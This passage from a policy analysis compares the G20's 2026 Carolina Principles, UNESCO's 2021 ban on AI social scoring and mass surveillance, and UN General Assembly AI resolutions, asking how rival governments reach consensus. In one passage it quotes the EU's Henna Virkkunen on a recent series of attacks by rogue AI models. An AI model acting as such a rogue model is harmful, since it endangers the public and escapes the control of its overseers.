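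The clause on human rights and democratic values has no qualifier. China's government calls its own system "whole-process people's democracy", so it can interpret "democratic values" as requiring no change. It may also have decided that a non-binding annex was not worth arguing over. The G20 does not publish its drafts, so outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more. *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, simply lists the agreement first among the digital results and notes that it was the G20's first on AI principles.

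Some evidence from the same month suggests that the stakes affected whether governments would agree. At the leaders' summit in Osaka, Japan launched the "Osaka Track", a process for negotiating rules on data that crosses borders. Stal (2024), in *AI and the G20*, calls it controversial and names India and South Africa, both of which had just accepted the AI principles. Data rules could have limited what those governments did at home, while the AI annex required almost nothing of them.

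### The Carolina Principles and their qualifiers

The Carolina Principles are 24 G20 commitments, grouped by the stage a technology has reached: research, testing and commercialisation, or adoption. Governments aim, for example, to provide regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out products under supervision with some rules suspended. They also aim to consider what society loses when it adopts a technology late. The principles never mention AI by name. Ministers dealt with AI directly in a longer statement issued the same day, the *G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement* (G20, 2026).

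The principles are so far the work of ministers only. As of 5 December 2026, they were still due to go to the leaders for formal adoption. The leaders' summit in Florida is set for 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026).

A count of the qualifiers in the Carolina Principles gives 14, which fall into four types.

| What the qualifier does | Wording | Number |
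|---|---|---|
| Lets a government decide when to act | "where appropriate" (four times), "where necessary", "where possible" | 6 |
| Puts domestic law or existing conditions first | "respective legal frameworks", "applicable legal frameworks" (twice), "applicable conditions" | 4 |
| Defers to a country's situation or authority | "national circumstances", "national sovereignty", "stages of technological development" | 3 |
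| Loosens the whole text | "flexible manner" | 1 |

The table leaves out five conditions, such as "where existing pathways are insufficient", because evidence could in theory show whether they are met. Another reader might include them, which would bring the total to 19.

Where the qualifiers appear matters more than how many there are. Only 9 of the 24 commitments have their own, so most look fairly firm when read alone. But the preamble contains four that apply to everything after it, including "national circumstances" and the instruction to apply the principles "in a flexible manner". That instruction makes the other 13 qualifiers largely unnecessary.

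The ministerial statement is even more heavily qualified. One sentence in its opening paragraph supports sector-specific rules "where appropriate", then adds qualifiers about national circumstances, levels of development and applicable legal frameworks. *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives*, a list of nine aims on AI skills that the G20 (2026) published alongside it, uses much the same qualifiers. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, presented this breadth as an advantage. He said the principles could be applied "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

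### How the EU and the United States can both comply

The EU accepted the Carolina Principles at a meeting where prominent guests used the EU as an example of what to avoid. Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) reports that Elon Musk told the ministers that new things in the EU are "generally default illegal". Yet neither the EU nor the United States has to change its policy to comply with the principles.

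One commitment is to focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and to fill gaps rather than duplicate protections. The EU can argue that its older laws on product safety and data protection did not deal with the risks of powerful general-purpose models, and that the AI Act filled the gap. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) calls the Act by far the world's most comprehensive legal framework on AI. The Act has also been in force since 2024, so it is now an existing legal framework itself, and another commitment favours relying on such frameworks "where possible".

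The American argument, which starts from the same sentence, is that courts, state laws and sector regulators already deal with most of the harm AI can do, so a broad federal law would duplicate them. The Trump administration responded narrowly to the new issues that advanced models raised, with a voluntary framework under which officials may examine some models for up to 30 days before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed to Axios that the government had reviewed the company's Astra model, and said that OpenAI "of course" took part even though the process was voluntary.

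Both readings are reasonable, but they differ over what "adequately" means, and no one has the authority to decide. In the acceptable-range model, each government can place the commitment inside its own range. If ministers had instead required developers to test models above a specified level of computing power, at least one of the two governments would probably have had to reject the commitment or change its policy.

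Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Axios that the contrast between the EU and the US was not "so like black and white", since Americans often reach similar safeguards through court cases. If she is right, the two share some interest in safety that barely appears in the principles. But she also said the EU was discussing its plans for testing models before release with its partners in the G7, a group of wealthy democracies that excludes China and Russia. The EU seems to prefer a smaller group of allies for this more concrete task.

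### What the host asked for and what members signed

The United States wanted more from the G20 than it got. Before the meeting, a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). On the first day, Reuters reported that the Americans were urging other governments to avoid creating rules for AI (Rozen and Whittington).

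Some press accounts describe the result as if the host had succeeded. A Bloomberg report, published in The Star as *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, said the principles call on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* said they urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators.

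Neither the principles nor the ministerial statement contains such a request. In the commitments on regulation, governments favour existing sector rules "where appropriate" and existing law "where possible", but accept that they will sometimes need new rules. This preference is much weaker than a ban, so a government could set up an AI regulator next year and plausibly argue that its existing agencies had left a gap.

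The ministers asked each government to make its own policy and to protect "national sovereignty" when it governs new technologies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". The call for sovereignty suits the United States, which opposes international regulation of AI, as well as China and Russia, which have long defended national control of the internet. The clause on international discussions suits governments that want international rules, such as the EU and China, though China wants a different form of them. Stan reported that Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

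The sentence looks like a negotiated compromise, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree took "an enormous amount of work". That supports the explanation that governments sign partly to shape the text. But without the drafts, it is impossible to tell who proposed which half of the sentence, or whether the Americans ever formally proposed a ban.

China's account of the meeting differs greatly from the American one. Vice Commerce Minister Jiang Chenghua cited a speech in which Xi had called for a global governance framework with broad consensus to take shape soon, Yicai reported. Jiang also argued for open-source AI, multilateralism and sharing research results. Yicai's report mentions the ministers' joint statement but not the Carolina Principles, which Lutnick's department presented as one of the meeting's main achievements.

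This is what we would expect if the shared wording hid a disagreement. Washington could tell its companies that the G20 had backed light regulation, and Beijing could keep arguing for global rules. It is also weak evidence, from one short news report, that China did not sign mainly for its reputation, since a government seeking credit for a text would normally mention it.

China could have blocked the principles, and that week it showed it was willing to use its veto. Its objections kept the G20's finance ministers, who were meeting elsewhere in North Carolina, from agreeing on a statement. Brown's *China's objections derail G20 finance statement* (2026) reports that language on huge trade surpluses was among the disputed points. The New Voice of Ukraine's *China blocks G20 economic communique over trade dispute* (2026) attributes the news to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, so this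 is the American account. China Daily's *G20 FM meeting ends without joint communique amid deep divisions* (2026) reports that the G20's foreign ministers later failed to agree on a statement as well.

The Carolina Principles left China's AI policy alone, while the finance text touched its economic model. This difference is a more likely explanation for China's consent to the principles than Xi's meeting with Trump, which was due within weeks. The meeting might have made China reluctant to start a dispute over technology, but China started one over trade anyway. Its consent is therefore decent evidence that it found the principles harmless, but much weaker evidence that it intends to follow them.

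The 2026 agreement was probably unanimous only among the governments that attended. Its signatories call themselves the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". Lutnick said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, but Bizcommunity's *G20 rift widens as South Africa excluded from key finance discussions* (2026) reported in April that the United States had refused to accredit South Africa, effectively shutting it out for the rest of the year.

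Virkkunen signed with reservations. In an interview after the meeting, she said that the EU was keen to encourage innovation but that AI was also creating new threats, including a recent series of attacks by rogue AI models. She said governments would have to coordinate closely, but that it is "not easy to agree among so many different countries". The ministers had made no specific commitment on such attacks, a risk close to those that a frontier safety threshold would address.

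### From trustworthy AI to innovation first

The principles that the G20 supported in 2019 are mostly about how developers and users of AI should behave, while the Carolina Principles are about how governments should treat developers. A government could in theory follow both by demanding safe systems and approving them quickly.

The change in emphasis is still large. In 2019 the G20 gave safety a principle of its own. The Carolina Principles do not contain the words "safe" or "safety", and they mention risk mainly as something to manage during tests or to balance against opportunities. "Human rights" and "democratic values" no longer appear, though there is one reference to members' commitments to "fundamental freedoms". "Trustworthy" still appears in three places, describing deployment, approaches to adoption and infrastructure.

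In their 2026 statement, the ministers "acknowledge" the G20's previous work, including the AI Principles, and do not repudiate it. The leaders had reaffirmed those principles in Johannesburg ten months earlier, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*. The United States boycotted that summit and Argentina entered reservations, according to the *Leaders' Declaration Analysis Report* (2026) from IEJ, a South African research institute.

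Governments probably cared about the wording of both texts. The Americans apparently wanted a stronger line on regulators and did not get it, and officials would hardly have spent so much effort on wording they thought worthless. Still, no government had to repeal a law after either text, which gives some support to the view that the words are empty and that governments will sign whatever the host proposes.

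Changed interests explain part of the shift. As AI became more valuable, governments had more reason to worry about falling behind. But the G20 had been moving towards innovation for years. The 2019 ministerial statement already praised regulatory sandboxes and promised to look at removing barriers to innovation. In New Delhi in 2023, the leaders committed themselves to a "pro-innovation" approach. In Rio de Janeiro a year later, they combined that approach with human rights, transparency and safety, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G20 Rio de Janeiro Leaders' Declaration*. The Carolina Principles of 2026 kept the theme of innovation but dropped most of what had accompanied it.

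The host's influence explains this better. The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the country that holds the presidency runs the meetings and sets much of the agenda. Nine months before Chapel Hill, the US secretary of state announced in *America Welcomes a New G20* (Rubio, 2025) that removing regulatory burdens would be one of three themes for the year. Japan had done something similar in 2019, when the ministers' statement included "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a human-centred future society. In both cases the other members accepted the host's theme and kept their existing policies.

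The United States also hosted the finance ministers whose statement failed, so hosting does not guarantee agreement. A host can steer the text when the other members see little at stake. A host that cared about frontier AI might well get the G20 to adopt a sentence on safety, but the Carolina Principles give no reason to think it could get a burdensome rule adopted.

The 2026 text probably reflects some real shared interests too. These governments all want economic growth, trained workers and research that leads to products, and most of the 24 commitments concern these goals. That is a plausible basis for cooperation on investment or skills, but it provides little support for a limit that could slow the development of the most profitable models.

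### Why the compliance scores are high

Researchers have tried to measure whether G20 members keep their promises on AI. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects commitments from each leaders' summit and grades every member on them. Its scale, taken from earlier work on the G7 (G20 Research Group, 2025), runs from −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment, through 0 for partial compliance, to +1 for full compliance. The group also reports averages as percentages, with −1 as 0% and +1 as 100%, so partial compliance counts as 50%.

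At the 2021 summit in Rome, the leaders promised to "advance the implementation of the G20 AI Principles" while considering the needs of small businesses. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (Dawe, Dobson and Ignatov, 2022) gives the members an average compliance score of +0.45, or 73%. Ten members received +1, including China, the United States and the EU. Nine received 0, including Russia, Saudi Arabia, Germany and Canada, and South Africa received −1.

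The analysts had to decide what counted as implementing the principles, and they used the five recommendations to governments: investing in research, building digital infrastructure, creating a helpful policy environment, training workers and cooperating internationally. A member scored +1 if it took "strong actions", such as spending money or changing laws, in all five areas and helped small businesses in at least some of them. It scored 0 if it took strong action in at least one area but fell short in others, or did nothing specific for small businesses.

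These are the recommendations that the G20 only took note of in 2019. The scoring rules do not test the principles it supported, such as those on safety, transparency and human rights. A government could therefore earn full marks while using AI to track its critics, if it also funded research, trained workers and did enough in the other areas.

The evidence for individual countries is also rather loose. Canada's entry includes a police programme to develop AI for getting into encrypted files, and Argentina's includes an investment in a nanotechnology plant. Australia was judged to have acted strongly in all five areas, partly because of a court ruling that an AI system cannot be an inventor, but it lost marks for not specifically supporting small businesses. A research centre at a Russian state academy in Moscow led the assessment of this commitment, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism,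 since Russia received only a 0.

Two years later every member received +1, for an average of 100%, but the promise had changed. In New Delhi the leaders had promised to promote international cooperation and "further discussions on international governance for AI". According to the *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra 2024), a member earned full marks by acting to promote both. The action did not have to be new, and a verbal affirmation could count towards cooperation. The rise from 73% to 100% therefore does not show that governments had become more careful with AI, because holding discussions is much easier than putting the principles into practice.

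Argentina's entry for 2023 begins with a seminar and a regional conference, then cites the UN General Assembly's AI resolution of March 2024, which the Assembly adopted without a vote. Every other G20 country could cite the same resolution merely because it had not objected, so a government can keep one vague promise by not opposing another.

A vague commitment is easy to score as kept because large governments do many things every year, and some of them will fit almost any general phrase. The analysts look for actions that match the promise but do not estimate what the government would have done without it. Downs and his co-authors need that estimate to judge an agreement's depth. Argentina would presumably have funded technology companies if the G20 had never discussed AI.

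The scores show that governments were active on AI and kept talking about it. They also suggest that the AI promises were not unusually hard to keep. Members averaged 70% on the 13 commitments graded in the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, close to the 2021 AI score, although the years and subjects differ. Grading compliance with a frontier safety threshold would require different evidence, such as records of how much computing power a developer used and whether it ran the required tests.

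## UNESCO's 2021 ban on social scoring and mass surveillance

Unlike the G20 principles, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence names uses of AI that a government should give up. Its paragraph 26 states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China and Russia were among the members that adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021.

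The ban is the hardest case for the view that rivals agree only on empty words, because a government that watches its whole population seems to have something to lose from it. China's endorsement surprised AI ethicists, according to Biometric Update's *AI ethics keeps getting more complex and surprising*. Monitaur's *China backs UN pledge to ban (its own) social scoring* (2021), a summary of a Politico report, described it as the first time China had signed an international organisation's principles against AI mass surveillance. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) noted that UNESCO's members included countries known to practise such surveillance.

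### How the clause entered the text

Governments added the ban themselves. In March 2020, UNESCO's director-general appointed 24 independent experts to write a first version, which they revised after a consultation that drew more than 50,000 comments. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which resulted from this work, mentions neither social scoring nor mass surveillance. Paragraph 26 says only that an AI method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, respect the document's values and have a sound scientific basis, and that a human should make the final decision in matters of life and death.

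Forty-eight member states and two observers then sent comments, and UNESCO's staff revised the draft in early 2021. In April, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital reviewed that version in *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). The review criticised the draft at some length for neglecting human rights but did not discuss social scoring or mass surveillance. In August, the organisation welcomed the reference to both practices as additional language in the final text. The clause was therefore probably added between April and June, while government delegates were negotiating.

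According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), delegates spent more than 40 hours over 12 days negotiating paragraphs 26 to 134, for which they had received over 300 amendments. The rapporteur does not mention who proposed the clause or whether anyone resisted it. One likely influence is the European Commission, which had proposed a law against social scoring by public authorities on 21 April, five days before the delegates' first session. VentureBeat's *UN recommendations point to need for AI ethics guidelines* also linked the two texts. If delegates did borrow the phrase, they left out the Commission's definition of it.

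The delegates approved their version on 25 June, and UNESCO published it as the *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). It is firmer than the experts' draft in some places and weaker in others.

| Subject | Experts' draft, September 2020 | Governments' text, June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Not mentioned | AI "should not be used" for either |
| Human rights when choosing an AI method | No "negative infringement" on the document's values | Use "must not violate or abuse human rights" |
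| Limits on rights | Trade-offs should take account of proportionality and legitimate purpose | Any limit must be lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate |
| Who monitors AI systems | Governments, companies, "independent civil society" and others | "the relevant stakeholders as appropriate" |
| Privacy principle | Includes a right to have data erased and "effective independent oversight" | Includes informed consent and protection by "judicial systems" |
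| Automated decisions | People have "the right to be aware" of them | People "should be fully informed" of them |

Governments strengthened the wording on what they should not do but weakened some provisions that would have helped outsiders check whether they were doing it. The experts had also suggested that UNESCO publish "a comparative index" of countries' AI ethics policies, but the adopted text leaves this out.

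### What governments objected to

The rapporteur's report attributes positions to seven member states by name, mostly because those states asked to be named. Iran and Russia appear far more often than the other five (the United Kingdom, Singapore, Japan, Poland and Morocco).

Russia persuaded the meeting to add that states would apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", although several delegations thought this was obvious. Russia and Iran tried and failed to delete a reference to the "precedence of human rights". Russia also argued that evaluating countries was not UNESCO's job, and that UNESCO should offer its assessment tools only on request. It objected to the phrase "gender diversity" and asked UNESCO to write "ethical impact assessment" in lower case.

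Yet the report records no Russian reservation about mass surveillance. Russia's delegation argued over capital letters, so it would presumably have objected to a clause it expected to restrict its police. Its silence is decent evidence that Russia thought the clause harmless, but there are other possible explanations. Russia recorded a general reservation that it might have difficulty implementing parts of the text, which could have covered surveillance. It may also have preferred not to be seen defending a practice that everyone else had agreed to condemn.

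China's position is harder to judge because the rapporteur never names it. Many entries refer only to "some Member States", so China could have spoken often without being named in the report. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) describes intense negotiation over every detail of the UNESCO text and numerous controversies among members.

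Democracies also protected their freedom of action. Delegates agreed to keep calling privacy a right, but the United Kingdom and Singapore asked the rapporteur to record that they would have preferred the wording in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That wording protects people from "arbitrary interference" with their privacy, which leaves more room for surveillance that a government considers lawful and justified.

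The text's lack of legal force helped keep its wording firm. When Russia and Iran asked for a reference to domestic law in a paragraph on open data, a large majority refused, arguing that the Recommendation was not binding and that everyone understood national laws would be respected. In the last discussion, on the duties of businesses, delegates again chose not to weaken the text too much, partly because they had already made a concession on its status by accepting the phrase "on a voluntary basis".

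Rivals might make the same exchange over frontier models, agreeing on a fairly exact safety threshold that each could ignore. The exchange would not help them agree on a threshold that somebody verifies, because a government could no longer treat it as optional.

### What the sentence leaves open

The South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that the text "bans" social scoring and mass surveillance, and quoted Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of it, who called them invasive and an infringement of human rights. "Ban" is a strong word for a sentence that says "should not" in a voluntary document. In the same paragraph, governments wrote that the use of AI "must not" violate human rights, but they did not use that firmer wording for the two practices.

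UNESCO's text doesn't define social scoring or mass surveillance. Banks in many countries score their customers, and a government could reasonably say that this is not "social". It is harder to decide what counts as mass surveillance. Suppose police point a camera at everyone entering a railway station, and software compares each face with a list of 500 suspects and deletes any that don't match within seconds. A civil liberties group would say the police had searched thousands of people, the police would say they had looked for 500, and the text gives no way to decide between them.

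The final text leaves other terms undefined, such as "just" societies. Global Partners Digital warned that members might interpret such terms subjectively and in ways that conflict with their human rights obligations.

The EU's AI Act shows that lawmakers can define social scoring. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. People can still dispute what counts as out of proportion, but EU courts can settle those disputes.

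The EU found it harder to agree on surveillance. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, counts the broad exceptions for defence, law enforcement and migration among the Act's "major loopholes". Even allied governments with a common court could define the practice only by listing cases in which they would still allow it. UNESCO's members avoided that argument by including no exceptions or definition, which is a good example of constructive ambiguity, whether or not they intended it.

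### Practice in China, Russia and the United Kingdom

Some of the surprise at China's endorsement came from a misunderstanding of its social credit system. China has no single national score for each citizen. The system its cabinet outlined in 2014 is a loose collection of records and blacklists kept by different agencies, and much of it concerns whether companies pay their taxes and follow the rules. Monitaur's summary, however, refers to a practice that Beijing uses "to score Chinese citizens based on their perceived trustworthiness".

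The best-known list, kept by the Supreme People's Court, is of people who have failed to obey a court judgment, often an order to pay a debt. They can be barred from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. Some cities have also experimented with points. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, gave each adult resident 1,000 points and adjusted the total for things such as volunteering and traffic offences. These local schemes mostly offered small rewards, and in late 2020 the central government told officials to penalise people only where laws and regulations allowed it. Most of these systems rely on clerks and ordinary databases rather than AI.

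China could therefore accept the wording on social scoring without changing much. Its government can say that a list of people who disobeyed a court is not a score and involves little AI, and that it has already restrained the cities that went further. Critics can answer that barring a debtor from trains is the kind of unrelated punishment that makes social scoring objectionable, but that argument is about the meaning of a term UNESCO did not define.

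The clause on mass surveillance is a much better test. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, finds that real concern for AI ethics there coexists with the state's use of AI for mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. In Xinjiang, the region where most of China's Uyghurs live, police have used a platform that combines data from checkpoints, cameras and phones to flag people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police app in 2019 and found that it treated behaviour such as using too much electricity as suspicious. In August 2022, nine months after China accepted the clause, the UN's human rights office described large-scale, systematic surveillance of the region's population.

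Russia has put facial recognition in the Moscow metro. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode it with a life-size cardboard figure of a well-known protester, and police arrested him there a week later. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2023 that the police had used facial recognition to find him and had violated his right to privacy. Russia continued this surveillance after the UNESCO vote. During 2022 police used the metro's cameras to detain opponents of the war in Ukraine, in some cases before they had protested.

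The United Kingdom, which took an active part in the UNESCO talks, also uses live facial recognition. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used it unlawfully, because the rules gave individual officers too much discretion, including over whom to put on the watchlist. The force changed its policy and resumed using the technology in 2022, and British police have since scanned millions of faces.

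These practices have very different consequences for the people affected. Someone flagged in Xinjiang could end up in a detention camp, while the man who sued South Wales Police won his case. But all three governments can make a similar argument that the clause does not cover their practices.

| Practice | How the government can interpret the clause |
|---|---|
| Police data platform in Xinjiang | It is counter-terrorism aimed at suspects, so it is not "mass" surveillance |
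| Facial recognition in the Moscow metro | Police are looking for people who have broken Russian law |
| Live facial recognition in the United Kingdom | Software checks faces against a limited watchlist and deletes the rest |

Paragraph 11 of the Recommendation also helps them, because it accepts limits on human rights that are lawful, reasonable, necessary and proportionate, and each government is the first judge of its own case. The British argument is the strongest of the three because independent courts have examined it. The Chinese one is the weakest because the platform collects data on people whom nobody suspects of anything, but UNESCO's text does not give anyone the authority to make these judgments.

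If the clause had instead required police to get a judge's approval each time they used facial recognition on a crowd, outsiders could have checked compliance fairly easily, at least where courts publish their orders. All three governments would probably have had to change their practice or object, and the consensus might not have survived. The actual clause is specific enough to make headlines but too vague for these governments to see themselves as breaking it.

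UNESCO's ban supports two of the four explanations of endorsement. Governments seem to disagree about what mass surveillance is, which fits the explanation that vague wording hides disagreement. They could also condemn it without giving anything up, which fits the explanation that they endorse principles for the sake of their reputations. The two are hard to separate here because no one asked for a definition. Governments may also have a small shared interest, since hardly any of them wants its citizens watched by a foreign government. Russia's work on the text fits the wish to shape it, but Russia mostly worked to keep UNESCO from evaluating its member states.

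### What UNESCO checks

Neither the members' regular reports nor UNESCO's readiness assessment measures compliance with the clause. The assessment is a questionnaire that countries use to examine how prepared they are to govern AI. It covers laws and regulation, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure.

Russia did not get the phrase "upon request" that it wanted for the assessments, but the phrase was hardly needed because, as other members pointed out, they had already limited UNESCO's help to "interested Member States". UNESCO published the assessment questionnaire in 2023, and dozens of countries have since used it, Chile among the first. The assessments typically identify gaps in data protection law, skills and statistics. They can show that a country has no privacy regulator, but they don't measure how many people its police identify by camera.

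A member's report is weak evidence of compliance because the government that runs the surveillance also writes the report. The Recommendation creates no inspectors and no procedure for finding a member in breach, so the lack of any such finding by December 2026 is not evidence of compliance either. OECD's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a May entry in its database of AI policies, still describes implementation as voluntary.

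One sentence in the Recommendation comes closer to a frontier safety threshold than anything in the G20 texts. The experts' draft called on states and international organisations to develop standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", so that others could judge whether a system complied, and governments kept this in the adopted text. China and Russia have therefore agreed, in a document without legal force, that safety thresholds should be developed.

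The sentence sets no level or deadline, and the same negotiations gave little sign that members wanted common rules. In their preamble, the experts had hoped that ethical standards would help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". Some governments replied that no one had a mandate to do this and that a variety of norms might be better. Delegates settled on "developing AI-related norms", but Russia entered a reservation because it considered even that premature.

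### The absence of the United States

The United States was not a member at the time, so it attended the drafting sessions only as an observer and took no part in the adoption. It rejoined in July 2023 without having to endorse the Recommendation separately. Two years later the Trump administration announced that it would leave again, objecting to UNESCO's social and cultural agenda and its admission of Palestine rather than to its work on AI. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, so the United States is still a member as of early December.

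UNESCO's consensus included China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the European democracies, but not the United States, which has the most frontier developers. It is therefore very weak evidence about whether the United States and China could agree on a limit for frontier models. The Star's *UN agency pushes AI ethics standards as US-China tech rivalry deepens* (2025) reported that analysts thought the Recommendation was still far from being a universal framework that governments could act on.

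### A standard that critics can cite

The best defence of the clause is that critics can quote it. Before the final negotiations, Global Partners Digital had argued that a non-binding text could still matter, because many governments would look to soft law for guidance while there was no AI treaty, and would cite UNESCO in other forums. It also thought a text open to every state would have more legitimacy than a European one. After the clause appeared, it added that the wording could guide others drafting rules.

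There is some evidence of such use. Journalists, including Politico's, cited the clause against China within days of its adoption. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) recounts that Latin American and Caribbean governments aligned themselves with UNESCO's AI principles in the Santiago Declaration of 2023. Chile's government went further in 2024 and sent its congress a bill that would prohibit some forms of social scoring. But the bill closely follows the categories of the EU's AI Act, so Chile might well have included that prohibition even without UNESCO's clause.

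None of these examples shows a government giving up a surveillance system because of the clause. They show that the clause has influenced what people write, mostly in countries already inclined to agree. A campaigner in Moscow can quote UNESCO's sentence to the police, whereas the G20 principles contain nothing as useful to quote, but the police can reply that they are only looking for suspects.

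## UN General Assembly resolutions: from consensus to divided votes

The United States was not part of UNESCO's consensus, but it is a member of the UN General Assembly, as are China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China, and no country asked for a vote on either. In November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees voted 79 to 57 to approve another general text, introduced by Russia. Like the other two, the Russian text was non-binding and dealt mostly with broad aims, so vague wording is not enough to produce consensus.

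### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265 on 21 March 2024 to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that will also benefit sustainable development (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). Unlike the G20, the Assembly explained its main phrase, but only with more adjectives. It describes such systems as "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and several other things. An official who wants to know whether a model is safe must therefore first decide whether it is ethical, and the resolution provides no test for safety or ethics.

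The resolution's firmest clause calls on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. Each government decides which risks are undue. The resolution also encourages governments, the media, individuals and many others "to develop and support regulatory and governance approaches" (quoted in SHOOTonline). Both a strict AI law and a voluntary code fit that description.

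China was among the 123 co-sponsors of the American resolution, according to the Morning Star, which is a clearer sign of approval than silence.

On 1 July, the United States in turn supported China's resolution 78/311, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. The resolution calls for a "free, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI, according to Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Beijing regards the restrictions as discrimination, but Washington regards them as a security measure, so it could support the phrase without lifting them. The two governments may also have been trading endorsements, since each could have denied the other's resolution consensus by calling a vote.

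Both resolutions apply only to AI "in the non-military domain". That exclusion removed the uses of AI on which rival governments have the most to lose, and it probably helped produce consensus as much as the undefined adjectives did. The same exclusion would be hard to make in a frontier safety threshold, because a limit on training a model would restrict both its civilian and its military uses. A company can sell the same model to hospitals and to a defence ministry, and a model that finds flaws in software can help users repair or exploit them.

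### The Global Digital Compact and the scientific panel

In September 2024 governments went beyond general aims and agreed to create a UN scientific panel on AI and a regular UN "global dialogue" on AI governance among governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The agreement is in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader declaration, the Pact for the Future.

The Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. Minutes earlier, Russia had proposed an amendment to the Pact stating that the UN should not intervene in matters within a country's domestic jurisdiction, and members had voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it. The official description "without a vote" is accurate for the final text but hides a major power's attempt to change it.

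Governments then spent months negotiating how the two bodies would work, and the drafts show that they could write precisely when precision protected them. Successive drafts were increasingly explicit about excluding military AI. The second draft, which the UN (2025) posted in June, only recalled that the Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The third clarified that the new resolution did too, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. The fourth UN draft, from July, stated that the resolution and the work of both bodies "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

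The result was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which members adopted without a vote on 26 August. It sets up a UN scientific panel on AI with 40 experts, no more than two from any one country, and requires one summary report a year. Rival governments can therefore agree on exact rules, at least when the rules apply to a UN panel and not to their own developers. The resolution also requires the panel's reports to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the scientists may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

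The UN's summary of statements at the meeting suggests that members valued different parts of the deal. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, stressed sovereignty, fair access and help building capacity. It added that the group's flexibility was not a compromise on its core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the place of non-governmental participants in the dialogue. The text passed without either bloc having to give up its emphasis.

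The American silence on the AI resolution is more interesting, because Donald Trump was already back in office. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. A delegation willing to vote alone on that text was presumably willing to do so on AI. Its silence is therefore decent evidence that Washington found the AI resolution tolerable, or at least had not yet decided to fight it.

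In September 2025 Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' efforts to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its AI panel by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN record of the meeting. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been called, as UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* also noted.

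Two of the panel's 40 experts are American and two are Chinese. The Republic reported that Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's abstention is therefore not evidence of its views on AI governance, and the vote tally is not an accurate measure of support for the panel.

### Votes on AI in the military domain

The Assembly discusses the excluded military uses in its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every member state. The committee has never reached consensus on an AI text. In November 2024 it approved a draft that encouraged states "to pursue efforts at all levels" to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI. Although the draft committed states to very little, Russia and North Korea voted against it and six governments abstained, according to the UN's *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial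 Intelligence in Military Domain*. Another 165 states, including the United States, voted in favour.

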